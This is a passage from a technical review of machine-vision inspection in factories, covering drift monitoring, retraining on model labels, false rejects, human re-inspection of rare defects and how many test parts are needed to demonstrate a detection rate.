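0.09*n* = 1.645√(0.99*n*) + 0.842√(0.90*n*).

The solution is about 732 days, or two years, during which about 73 defective parts would escape instead of seven. The calculation also assumes that prevalence stays constant and that the factory knows the old average exactly. If better process control reduced prevalence from 100 to 91 ppm, the count would fall by the same amount and the factory would have no reason to worry.

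The delay is shorter when defects are more common or the decline is larger. At a prevalence of 1%, the same decline would show in about a week, and at 100 ppm a fall to 50% detection would show in about three weeks. Tracking all rejected parts instead of confirmed defects makes the delay much longer. At a 1% false-reject rate, about 100 good parts are also rejected each day, and random variation in that number would hide a fall in detection from 99% to 90% for about 200 years.

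### Challenge parts

A factory can check for decline without waiting for natural defects by sending parts with known defects, called challenge parts, through the station. Some standards require these parts. Suppose the factory runs 50 and raises an alarm if the station misses three or more. If the detection rate has fallen to 90%, one test raises the alarm 89% of the time, which is better than two years of counting natural defects. If the rate is still 99%, a test raises a false alarm 1.4% of the time, or about five times a year with daily tests.

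Small declines are harder to detect. A fall from 99% to 97% triples the number of escapes, but the same test would raise an alarm only 19% of the time. These figures also assume that each test uses a fresh random sample of defects. A factory that keeps a box of challenge parts tests the same 50 each time, so it would never detect a decline that affects only other defects. However, reusing the same parts lets the factory see gradual changes if it records their scores as well as the verdicts. If a crack's score slides from 0.9 to 0.6 over a month, the factory can tell that something is wrong before the score drops below a threshold of 0.5.

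Challenge parts test the lamp, lens, camera and software together, but only for the defects they contain. In the earlier example of the worn mould, the detection rate fell from 98% to 89% only because pitted parts, which the station sometimes misses, became more common. A set of 45 scratched and five pitted challenge parts would give the same results before and after the mould wore, because the station had not changed. The set would also not include any new kind of defect.

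The test also checks the detector only at the moments when it runs, so a morning test will miss a problem caused by afternoon sunlight. Operators may also place challenge parts more carefully than the conveyor places ordinary ones, and repeated handling can add scratches that make the parts easier to detect. If the software retrains on recent images, engineers have to keep challenge parts out of the training data, or the test will measure how well the detector has memorized them.

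### Monitoring without labels

Some monitors work without known defects or human verdicts. They compare recent images, or the detector's scores for them, with a reference set and raise an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested such monitors at the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering with Audi. Experts had told them that wrong verdicts in daily operation came mainly from hardware problems, such as bad focus or lighting. They used 6,131 photographs of good and faulty sheet-metal parts from a car maker's press shop. A classifier had already reached an F1 score of up to 98% in telling the good parts from the faulty ones.

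Comparing whole images is impractical because each contains over three million numbers, so the monitors first reduce each image to a short description. One version uses 2,048 numbers from inside the trained classifier, another uses features from a network not trained on the parts, a third uses the classifier's output scores, and a fourth uses its final classifications. A statistical test then compares the new descriptions with the reference ones and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The monitor reports drift if the p-value is below 5%.

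When the new images came from the same source as the reference images, none of the versions raised a false alarm. Jin and colleagues then simulated two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, underexposure and overexposure. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detected all six faults with every type of description. The other statistical test missed overexposure when it used the classifier's output scores.

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller samples, using the output scores and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The monitor detected one kind of blur and one kind of noise with only 50 images. It first detected overexposure at 600 images, where the p-value was 0.02, compared with 0.55 at 500. They suggest that the change in lighting was smaller than the other simulated faults. On the line that makes 10,000 parts a day, 600 images take less than an hour and a half to collect.

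However, that speed would produce many false alarms. The line would run about 16 checks a day, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean nearly one false alarm a day. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would cut this to about one every two months, but the monitor would then need more images or a larger change to detect drift. The reference images also have to come from normal production. Nearly half the press-shop photographs showed faulty parts, so a monitor that used them as its reference would probably report drift on any healthy line.

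A monitor that judges each image separately doesn't have to wait for a sample, but it has far less information. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three open-source tools on aerial photographs. Tests on groups of 16 to 64 images generally worked better as the groups grew, though how much better depended on the test, the classifier and the dataset. Tests on single images had an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95% of images from a different dataset, they also flagged 83% to 88% of familiar images. Factory images vary much less than aerial photographs, so a single-image monitor might do better on a production line.

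Slow changes can also escape detection. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) points out that the appearance of good parts on a production line changes gradually as tools wear, sensors degrade and material batches vary. If a lamp loses 0.1% of its brightness a day, comparing each day's images with the previous day's will show almost no change, although the lamp will be 26% dimmer after 300 days. Comparing them with a fixed reference set from the day of approval would eventually reveal the change.

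Monitors that adjust their own alarm limits carry a similar risk. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that a fixed limit does not suit industrial data, whose statistics fluctuate. Its method divides the data into windows, measures how much they differ, and updates its estimate of normal variation as more windows arrive. This should reduce false alarms on a noisy line, but the monitor could come to treat slow damage as normal. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, instead apply classical statistical process control to models whose true labels are delayed, though their work at American Express did not involve factories.

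None of these monitors measures the detection rate. If the number of pitted parts rose from 10 to 100 per million, as in the worn-mould example, only about one in nine samples of 600 images would contain a defective part of any kind, so the monitor would usually have nothing to detect.

### Telling a fault from a harmless change

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to find out what changed. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues tested their monitors on faulty parts alone, to imitate a machine that had suddenly started making only bad ones. In another, they built the reference set from two types of camera and tested on images from a third. Every version of the monitor gave a p-value of 0 in both cases, although the faulty parts call for stopping the press and the new camera may only require a new reference set. Jin and colleagues leave distinguishing harmful from harmless drift to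 future work.

Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, address this problem in steel rolling, where rolls press a strip to the required thickness. A new product requires different settings, which change the sensor readings much as a failing bearing might. The researchers warn that software that adapts automatically can treat a failure as a new product and adjust to it.

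One method uses a drift detector to identify when sensor readings change, then adapts a model that finds defective sections of a strip. It also calculates how much each sensor contributed to the model's outputs before and after the change. In a simulated bearing failure, the contribution of a motor-current signal that an expert had named as important dropped below zero as the failure began. The operator is supposed to notice such a change, look at the raw signal and decide whether to stop the line.

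The example shows how an explanation could help, but not how often operators would decide correctly. The model also starts adapting while the operator is still deciding. An inspection system could keep the old model running until someone has found the cause, though it would produce more false rejects in the meantime. Sensor names may also help an engineer more than pixels, because a drop in motor current points to a machine, whereas unusual pixels may fit a dirty lens, a new coating or a worn tool.

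### Retraining on the model's own labels

After conditions change, the factory may want to retrain the detector on recent images. Labelling them by hand is slow, so some systems train on labels produced by the current model. This is a form of continuous training and, unlike the adaptation methods described earlier, it treats the model's labels as correct.

Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024), in *Trimming the Risk*, trained one classifier to inspect printed popsicle sticks and another to inspect glass bottles, each on about 1,200 images. Both met the engineering team's minimum F1 score of 90% on validation images but scored lower on the production line. The production images, 356 of sticks and 455 of bottles, came from periods when the classifiers did especially badly, so these results don't represent typical performance.

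The method first discards images on which the model has low confidence. It adjusts the confidence scores to better match how often the model is right, then picks the lowest cut-off at which the model reaches an F1 score of 95% on the remaining validation images. This filter did little on production images. The model mislabelled 32.7% of the bottle images, and most of these errors passed the filter, amounting to 30.5% of all bottle images. Under changed conditions, the bottle model was nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

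A second filter therefore removes images that look too different from the original training data. One network compresses each image into 64 numbers, and a colour histogram counts how many pixels fall into each range of brightness. A model trained on these measurements of the original images then rejects outliers. Together, the two filters reduced the mislabelled images to 8.9% of all stick images and 5.5% of all bottle images. However, they also threw out many correct labels, and about 15% of the images left for training still had the wrong label.

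Finally, the system trains the current model further on the remaining images and checks it on a mixture of old and new ones. Abbassi and colleagues compared this method with plain continuous training, which uses every image. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Product | Model | Original validation images | Production images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks | Before retraining | 93.2 | 45.8 |
| Sticks | Plain retraining | 91.7 | 48.8 |
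| Sticks | Filtered retraining | 88.0 | 59.7 |
| Bottles | Before retraining | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Bottles | Plain retraining | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Bottles | Filtered retraining | 93.8 | 79.1 |

Plain retraining made the bottle model worse on both old and new images. Filtering prevented this, but the gain on production images was only 2.5 points. The stick model gained 14 points but remained far below the team's minimum. The production scores may be somewhat too high, because Abbassi and colleagues calculated them on all the production images, including those used for retraining.

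Experts then found that a damaged ink dispenser in the printer had smudged the sticks, whereas the defects in the training data were mostly pale, off-centre or incomplete prints. On the bottle line, the camera's exposure did not suit the surrounding light, and a new defect had appeared, an open mark on the body of the bottle. The model classified bottles with this mark almost at random. The second filter removed most images of them and kept images in which only the brightness had changed, which explains why retraining did not make the model worse.

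Abbassi and colleagues recommend using the retrained stick model, since future prints will probably resemble recent ones, and alerting the maintenance team to the fault. But if the team repairs the dispenser, the prints will return to their old look, on which the retrained model scores 88.0% and the old one 93.2%. The factory should at least keep the old model. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the procedure would not teach the model the new defects. If the model labels smudged prints as good, its next training set can include more smudged prints labelled as good, and the filter can only leave them out.

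### Labels from re-inspection

Human verdicts from re-inspection are better labels than the model's own, but they cover only the flagged parts. In the example of a million parts, re-inspection labels the 9,999 false rejects and 80 caught defects but none of the 20 escapes. Retraining on these labels can therefore correct the model for rejecting good parts but not for accepting defective ones. False rejects may fall while escapes rise, and the factory cannot count the escapes.

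*Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (Erkinov, 2026) proposes a system in which a one-class detector scores every section of carpet and inspectors label the high-scoring ones, which then train classifiers. At intervals, the system refreshes the detector's memory with current normal material to follow changes in yarn and colour. A fault that scores low would never reach an inspector, and it could enter the refreshed memory as normal carpet. The proposal has no measured results, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Sending inspectors a random sample of low-scoring sections as well could help the factory estimate this.

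Correcting false rejects can nonetheless improve a detector if the verdicts are right. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* describes a system that lets a quality engineer edit PatchCore's memory directly. When the engineer marks a flagged part as good, the system adds the part's patches to the memory, so similar parts get lower anomaly scores. A safer version adds only patches unusually far from those already stored. This avoids retraining, which can take weeks to months in regulated plants, including the time to escalate the problem and revalidate the model.

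When the detector started from ten good images, the corrections significantly improved the AUROC on 12 of the 15 MVTec AD products and harmed none. They closed a median of 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. Correcting false rejects produced the entire gain. Correcting escapes, by removing stored patches close to the missed defect, did almost nothing. For this method, it may therefore matter little that re-inspection finds no escapes to correct.

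The experiment used the dataset's correct answers as its verdicts, but real inspectors make mistakes. In See's study, people accepted 15% of defective parts. At that rate, re-inspection would mark 12 of the 80 caught defects as good. Their patches would enter the memory, and similar defects would then pass. People may do better when a machine has already pointed to a spot, but the experiment did not test this.

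Such a system also needs a separate test set, because the images an engineer has corrected are partly in its memory. Testing on them pushes the AUROC toward 1.0 whether or not the detector has improved on other parts.

Compressing the memory can increase the effect of defects accidentally included in the training images. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) mixed a few defective patches into the good training images and found that the usual selection rule, which favors rare patches, stored a disproportionately large number of them. A method that removed nearly all of them located defects better in all 12 matched comparisons. But when the experiment varied how much the system retained, the cleanest memory did not perform best. A factory therefore has to test a refreshed memory on known defects rather than judge it by purity alone.

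Repeated updates can also make a detector lose abilities it learned earlier. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark that presents detectors with a sequence of products and conditions, found that performance depends on the structure of the sequence as well as on the detector, so a method that performs well through one series of updates might not through another. According to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, nobody had published a test of such methods on logical defects by May 2026.

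### Locked models and trial runs

A factory can instead lock the model, so that it changes only when engineers replace it. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes this as normal practice for the highest-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves. Manufacturers validate the software before use and must validate it again after any retraining.

Locking a model prevents it from learning to accept a defect, but the conditions around it still change. Under established European and US device rules, manufacturers routinely recheck the calibration of tools that measure a quantity. Pass/fail inspections are generally exempt from these rechecks unless the manufacturer finds a nonconforming product. If the inspection itself should have found that product, a decline in its performance can delay the recheck.

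Zanon Diaz and colleagues recommend monitoring locked models too. They suggest recording the network's internal features, so that engineers can compare their distribution over time, and storing every image of a defect and a random sample of accepted images. Storage is expensive, and some manufacturers keep no production images. Without stored images, engineers who learn of an escape cannot find out whether the defect was visible in the picture or when similar parts began to pass.

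Before validation, they also propose running a new model on the line for two to three months with its verdicts hidden while people keep inspecting by hand. This covers the parts the model would have accepted, which ordinary re-inspection does not. On the line with 10,000 parts a day and a prevalence of 100 ppm, 60 to 90 defective parts would arrive in that time. People would miss some of these, and if the model missed the same ones, the comparison would count them as correctly accepted.

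## False rejects, threshold changes and human re-inspection

Even a 1% false-reject rate creates a lot of re-inspection work. In the example with a million parts at 100 ppm, people have to re-inspect 10,097 rejected parts, of which 98 are defective. At one minute per part, that takes 168 hours. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes how staff pull a rejected part off the line, review it by hand, often clear it, and return it or scrap it. Staff who have to keep the line moving therefore want the station to reject fewer parts, but most quick ways of doing this also let more defective parts through.

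### How false rejects cause escapes

The simplest remedy for false rejects is to raise the threshold. *Why Vision Systems Fail*, a trade article, describes someone doing this without finding the cause. After several such changes on different shifts, nobody knows the originally validated settings. The article gives no data, but a simple model can illustrate how missed defects increase. Suppose the scores of good and defective parts follow two bell curves of equal width, and staff halve the false-reject rate three times.

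| False-reject rate | Detection rate | False rejects per million parts | Escapes per million parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 9,999 | 2.0 |
| 0.5% | 96.4% | 5,000 | 3.6 |
| 0.25% | 94.2% | 2,500 | 5.8 |
| 0.125% | 91.3% | 1,250 | 8.7 |

Each step lowers the detection rate by only two or three percentage points, but together the steps more than quadruple the escapes. The people making the changes see false rejects fall by 87%, while confirmed defects fall only from 98 to 91 per million parts, a drop that could easily be chance.

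Staff can also mask the part of the image that causes the false alarms. If a reflective edge covers 5% of the image and causes half the false rejects, masking it removes those rejects, but the station then misses every defect there. If defects were spread evenly over the part, escapes would rise from 2 to about 7 per million. They would rise further on a part that tends to crack at its edges, as engine blades can.

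Running a rejected part through the station again, as operators did at the electronics plant described earlier, clears most falsely rejected parts but also gives defective parts another chance to pass. If errors are random, a second attempt cuts the false-reject rate from 1% to 0.01% and doubles escapes from 2 to 4 per million, a tradeoff that a factory might reasonably choose and validate. But if staff allow up to ten attempts, 18 of the 100 defective parts will pass. Errors caused by a reflection are not random, but wiping or turning the part may move the reflection and let a defective part pass.

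Bypassing the station lets through the most defective parts per hour. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day with a defect rate of 100 ppm, one day without inspection lets through one defective part on average, the same number that gets through in 50 days of normal running.

### False calls on circuit boards

Electronics makers call a false reject a false call. Cameras check the solder joints after the boards leave the oven, and an operator looks at every joint the machine flags. EPP Europe's *eliminating false calls with 3d aoi technology* describes how smaller components and lead-free solder led to more missed defects, so engineers made the machines more sensitive, and the resulting false calls slowed production. Evertiq, another trade publication, carries a vendor's estimate that 30% to 80% of alarms are false, depending on the inspection program.

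Measured rates can be higher. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) analysed nine days of production-line data, covering 15,387 identical boards with nearly 6 million solder pins. The machine flagged about 0.4% of the pins, an average of more than one per board. An operator judged about 4% of the flagged pins defective. A second operator examined those under a microscope and cleared about a fifth of them, so roughly 97% of the alarms were false. The paper is inconsistent about which inspection stage the 4% refers to, but this reading fits its description of the data.

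*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) used a different public dataset, on which about 99% of the alarms were false. Such figures do not necessarily mean that the machine is bad, since about 99% of the rejects in the 100 ppm example are also false.

Neither dataset shows how often operators pass real defects. On the line that Rao and colleagues studied, the second operator examined only the pins that the first had called bad, so any bad joint that the first operator cleared appears in the data as a false call.

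### Filters that remove false alarms

A factory can add a second model, or filter, that decides which alarms an operator needs to check. The filter saves labour, but any real defect it dismisses continues down the line.

Pfab and Rothering, of Siemens, tested such filters on measurements of individual solder pins. They wanted a filter that removed at least 40% of the false calls while passing no more than 1% of the true defects. They trained and tested several kinds of model on the older half of the data, splitting it at random, as most researchers do. They repeated this ten times because the results depend partly on chance. Two models, both built from many decision trees, met the targets on average, though the results varied a lot between runs. They then applied both models to the newer half of the data, divided into five consecutive periods. The table gives the averages in percent.

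| Period | True defects passed, balanced random forest | False calls removed, balanced random forest | True defects passed, random forest | False calls removed, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 10.2 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 48.7 | 14.6 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 65.3 | 15.0 | 65.4 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 78.0 | 10.9 | 76.0 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 41.5 | 11.0 | 39.7 |

Both filters passed at least five times as many true defects as the target allowed, starting in the first period. They still removed many false calls, so the operators would have noticed mainly a lighter workload. The random split had hidden the problem because some clusters of measurements appear only at certain times, and a random split puts examples from every period into both the training and the test data. Pfab and Rothering recommend testing on the most recent data instead.

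Choosing the threshold using the correct answers for the test data can also make a filter look better than it is. With a threshold chosen this way, another model, XGBoost, could remove 92.5% of the false calls within the 1% limit. But a factory has to fix the threshold beforehand. With a threshold fixed that way, XGBoost's average score was only 0.16 on a scale where a run that breaks the limit scores slightly below zero. This suggests that only about two of its ten runs stayed within the limit.

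In the million-part example, a filter that performed like the random forest in the first period would cut false rejects from 9,999 to about 3,300. It would also pass 10 of the 98 defective parts the station had caught, raising escapes from 2 to 12.

Pfab and Rothering point out that a filter also removes the labels needed to monitor it, because nobody checks the alarms it dismisses. They suggest checking a random sample of the dismissed parts, which takes far fewer checks than auditing accepted parts because the defects are concentrated in a much smaller group. In the example, the filter dismisses about 6,700 parts, 10 of them defective. Checking about 1,700 of these gives a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, whereas the earlier audit of accepted parts needed about 138,000 checks.

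Written rules like those at the Bosch station avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on one period's data, but they do depend on the network's output. In the tip region of the needle, for example, the rules that Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade describe ignore any detection that the network does not label as tip damage. If the network detects real tip damage but mislabels it, the detection no longer counts towards rejection. This caused no escapes in Bosch's test.

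### Rare defects at re-inspection

False rejects also make re-inspection less reliable, because they lower the share of re-inspected parts that are defective, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that reducing the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms and road scenes.

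The prevalence for a re-inspector is the share of flagged parts that are defective, which is 0.97% in the 100 ppm example. If re-inspectors missed 30% of the defective parts, they would clear 29 of the 98 that the station had caught, raising escapes from 2 to 31 per million parts.

The laboratory figure may not carry over to a factory, however. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, much like raising a station's threshold, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations and was larger when people learned after each image whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Re-inspectors rarely get such feedback,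 so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias.

A re-inspector often judges one marked spot instead of searching a whole image. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified single items without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more borderline items in it. If re-inspectors did the same as defects became rarer, they would scrap more good parts instead of passing more defective ones.

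The best evidence that people miss more targets in real work when targets are rare comes from medicine. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session. According to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The cases were the same, but the dedicated session may also have made the radiologists more attentive.

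A particular type of defect can be much rarer than defects as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players spot illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the 100 ppm example, a defect type that accounts for a tenth of all defects would appear in only about 0.1% of the flagged parts.

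Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention. If that is right, shorter shifts might help, but if people miss targets because they expect to find nothing, the factory has to change what they expect.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

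*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested spreading the extra targets through the task instead. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 images. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more Ts in the other images. This worked as well as showing the extra targets in a burst, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added images. A later experiment suggested that the added images work by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

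Airport screening software similarly inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage and afterwards tells the screener they were not real. A factory whose re-inspectors judge images on a screen could mix in stored pictures of real defects without risk of shipping a defective part. On the line that makes 10,000 parts a day, re-inspectors see about 101 flagged parts a day, one of them defective. Adding 20 stored pictures a day would raise the share of images that show a defect from 1% to 17%. The results for T and O suggest that the pictures would have to cover every type of defect that matters.

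### How people use the machine's verdict

A re-inspector who trusts the machine too much will scrap good parts it has flagged. One who has cleared a hundred false alarms in a row may trust it too little and clear a defective part. If re-inspectors also check parts the machine has accepted, too much trust leads to escapes.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested how people use a machine's verdict at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Workers had up to 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which (14%) showed defects. Everyone saw a picture of a good board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. They were told that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious areas. The analysis covered 48 workers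 with an average of almost 14 years' experience. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards caught | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 |
| Average of the rates for good and defective boards | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | – |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | – |

Workers who saw only the score caught about 23 of the 28 defective boards on average, while the AI alone would have caught 26. These workers must therefore have passed three to five of the 26 boards that the AI had correctly flagged, or 12% to 19%. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives at most 8%. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps.

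The figures for wrong verdicts are weaker evidence. The AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 images, missing two defective boards and flagging three good ones, and errors on five other images might have given a different result. Senoner and colleagues also excluded two workers who had approved every board and who would let every defect through in a factory. Including them did not change the conclusions.

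A parallel experiment with 113 radiologists was less encouraging. They judged 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions. Heatmaps raised their average accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4%. Those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% for those without. The heatmaps seem to have made radiologists follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. This AI was also wrong on only five images, so the difference in overruling is uncertain.

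Heatmaps therefore probably help most when workers can easily check the marked area, as with a missing component on a circuit board. The experiment also had far more defects than a factory would, and workers judged every board rather than only the flagged ones. If 99 out of 100 alarms were false, workers might soon learn to ignore the heatmaps.

### Mixing accepted images into re-inspection at CERN

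*Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (Grönroos, Pierini and Chernyavskaya, 2023) presents a re-inspection procedure that also checks some of the images the machine accepts. The silicon sensors are for a particle detector at CERN. They are not safety-critical, but scratches and dust can cause them to fail electrically. A microscope takes several hundred pictures of each sensor, most of which show nothing wrong.

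The software uses an autoencoder trained on normal images to rebuild each image. The autoencoder rebuilds unusual marks poorly, so they stand out when the software subtracts the rebuilt image from the original. A classifier then examines the difference in small squares. If it flags any square, the whole image goes to an inspector.

The inspector also receives 10% of the images that the software classified as normal. Grönroos and colleagues reasoned that an inspector who saw only flagged images would tend to trust the software and confirm them all as defective. For each image, the inspector can accept or reject the squares that the software marked, or add new ones. These verdicts are also used to monitor and retrain the software.

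To test the software, the team labelled all 5,030 images from 15 sensors by hand. The software caught 97.5% of the images with defects and flagged 6.3% of the normal ones, so about 85% of the images needed no human check. It missed 12 images with defects, of which ten showed light scratches or small dust particles and two showed types of defect new to the software.

The software flagged about 745 images and accepted about 4,285. Checking an extra 10% of the accepted images would add about 430, so the inspector would see 23% of all images instead of 15%. On average, the extra images would contain about one of the 12 missed defects, and the chance of finding at least one is 72%. Multiplying the number found by ten gives an estimate of all the missed defects, which becomes more reliable as the inspector checks more sensors.

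The extra images also provide examples of new defects for retraining. The team retrained the classifier with about twice as many defective squares and tested it on 890 other images, 136 of them with defects. It missed five of the defective images, down from seven, and false alarms fell from 15.0% to 12.2%.

The team did not compare inspectors with and without the extra images, so the effect on the inspectors' judgement is unknown. Inspectors may also be able to tell from an image without marked squares that the software classified it as normal.

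The method suits CERN because about 9% of its images show defects. Adding the normal images lowers the share of defective images that the inspector sees from 62% to about 39%, which is still high. In the 100 ppm example, 10% of the accepted parts would be about 99,000 parts, nearly ten times as many as the station rejects, and would contain 0.2 escapes on average. Adding them would lower the share of defective parts that people see from 0.97% to 0.09%. With defects that rare, people would probably miss many that the station had caught. A factory with so few defects would have to use a much smaller sample of accepted parts and add known defects to keep its re-inspectors alert.

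## How many test parts it takes to show that defects are caught

Before relying on an inspection station, a factory usually runs known defective parts through it and counts the misses. Even if the station misses none, the number of parts tested limits how high a detection rate the factory can claim.

### Tests without a miss

If a station's detection rate is *p*, the chance that it catches *n* independent defective parts in a row is *p*^*n*. To claim a rate of at least *p* with 95% confidence, the factory has to keep the chance of a lucky pass at or below 5%, as in the earlier calculation for false rejects:

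*p*^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

To show a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a factory needs to test 29 defective parts and catch them all, because 0.9^29 is 0.047, which is below 0.05, while 0.9^28 is 0.052. For 99%, it needs 299 parts. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give 95% confidence and 99% detection as typical targets for high-risk inspections of medical devices.

Bosch's station caught all 104 defective needles in its test. By this formula, the result supports a detection rate of at least 97.2%, so the station could be missing up to 28 of every 1,000 defective needles.

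Each miss raises the number of parts needed.

| Detection rate to show, at 95% confidence | Parts needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the factory tests only 29 parts, one miss lowers the detection rate it can claim from 90.2% to 84.7%, and two misses lower it to 79.8%.

Before the test starts, the factory has to decide how many misses to allow. If it instead repeats the 29-part test with fresh parts until the station passes, each repeat raises the chance of a pass. A station that catches 90% of defective parts has a 4.7% chance of passing a single test, but a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten. Repeating the test is tempting because good stations often fail. A station that catches 99.9% of defective parts still has about a one in four chance of missing at least one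 of 299.

Running the same part through the station again does not increase *n*. NASA's *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) rules out repeat measurements as a substitute for new specimens. If a factory runs ten cracked parts through a camera station 30 times each, it gets 300 results, but the station may give the same result every time it inspects a given part. The test still covers only ten cracks, and detecting all ten supports a detection rate of only 74%.

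The result also holds only for defects like those in the test. Suppose 269 of the 299 parts have scratches and 30 have pits, and the station catches them all. The factory can claim 99% for that mixture, but the 30 pits alone support only 90%, so the 99% claim would no longer be justified after a change like the worn mould described earlier. The test supports no claim about defect types it didn't include, such as burns. The factory would need 2,990 parts to show 99% separately for ten defect types.

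At one defective part a day, the line in the earlier examples would take about ten months to produce even 299, and someone would have to find them without relying on the station under test. Engineers therefore often make defects on purpose, and they also try to learn more from each one.

### Detection rate by defect size

A zero-miss test gives one detection rate for a whole set of defects, although a station usually catches large defects more often than small ones. Damage-tolerance designers need to know which crack sizes the inspection can miss. Engineers in non-destructive testing (methods such as ultrasound and X-rays that leave the part usable) therefore use a probability-of-detection curve, which gives the detection rate for each defect size.

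According to the damage-tolerance handbook on the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth program, NASA has qualified its suppliers by testing them on cracks of one fixed size, while the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve of detection probability against crack size. The main guide to doing so is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009).

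The simplest data are hits and misses. Engineers inspect parts with cracks of known size *a* and record whether the inspection caught each one. They then fit a logistic curve,

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*a*,

where *p* is the detection rate at size *a*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of detection, so each extra millimetre multiplies the odds by the same factor. A computer chooses the two numbers *β*₀ and *β*₁ that make the observed hits and misses most likely. Engineers often use the logarithm of *a* instead of *a* if it fits better.

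Suppose a factory tests 70 cracked parts, ten at each of seven lengths.

| Crack length (mm) | Caught, out of 10 | Detection rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 79% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 93% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 98% |

The best fit is *β*₀ = −5.28 and *β*₁ = 13.2 per millimetre. The curve reaches 90% where 13.2*a* − 5.28 = ln 9 = 2.20, which gives *a* = 0.57 mm, the size engineers call a90.

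A different set of 70 cracks would give a slightly different curve, so the factory also calculates a lower 95% confidence limit for the detection rate at each size. In this example, the limit reaches 90% at 0.68 mm. Designers use this larger size, called the a90/95. If the factory repeated the whole study many times, the a90/95 would be at least as large as the true a90 about 95% of the time. With 280 cracks and the same proportions of hits, the a90 would still be 0.57 mm, but the a90/95 would fall to 0.61 mm.

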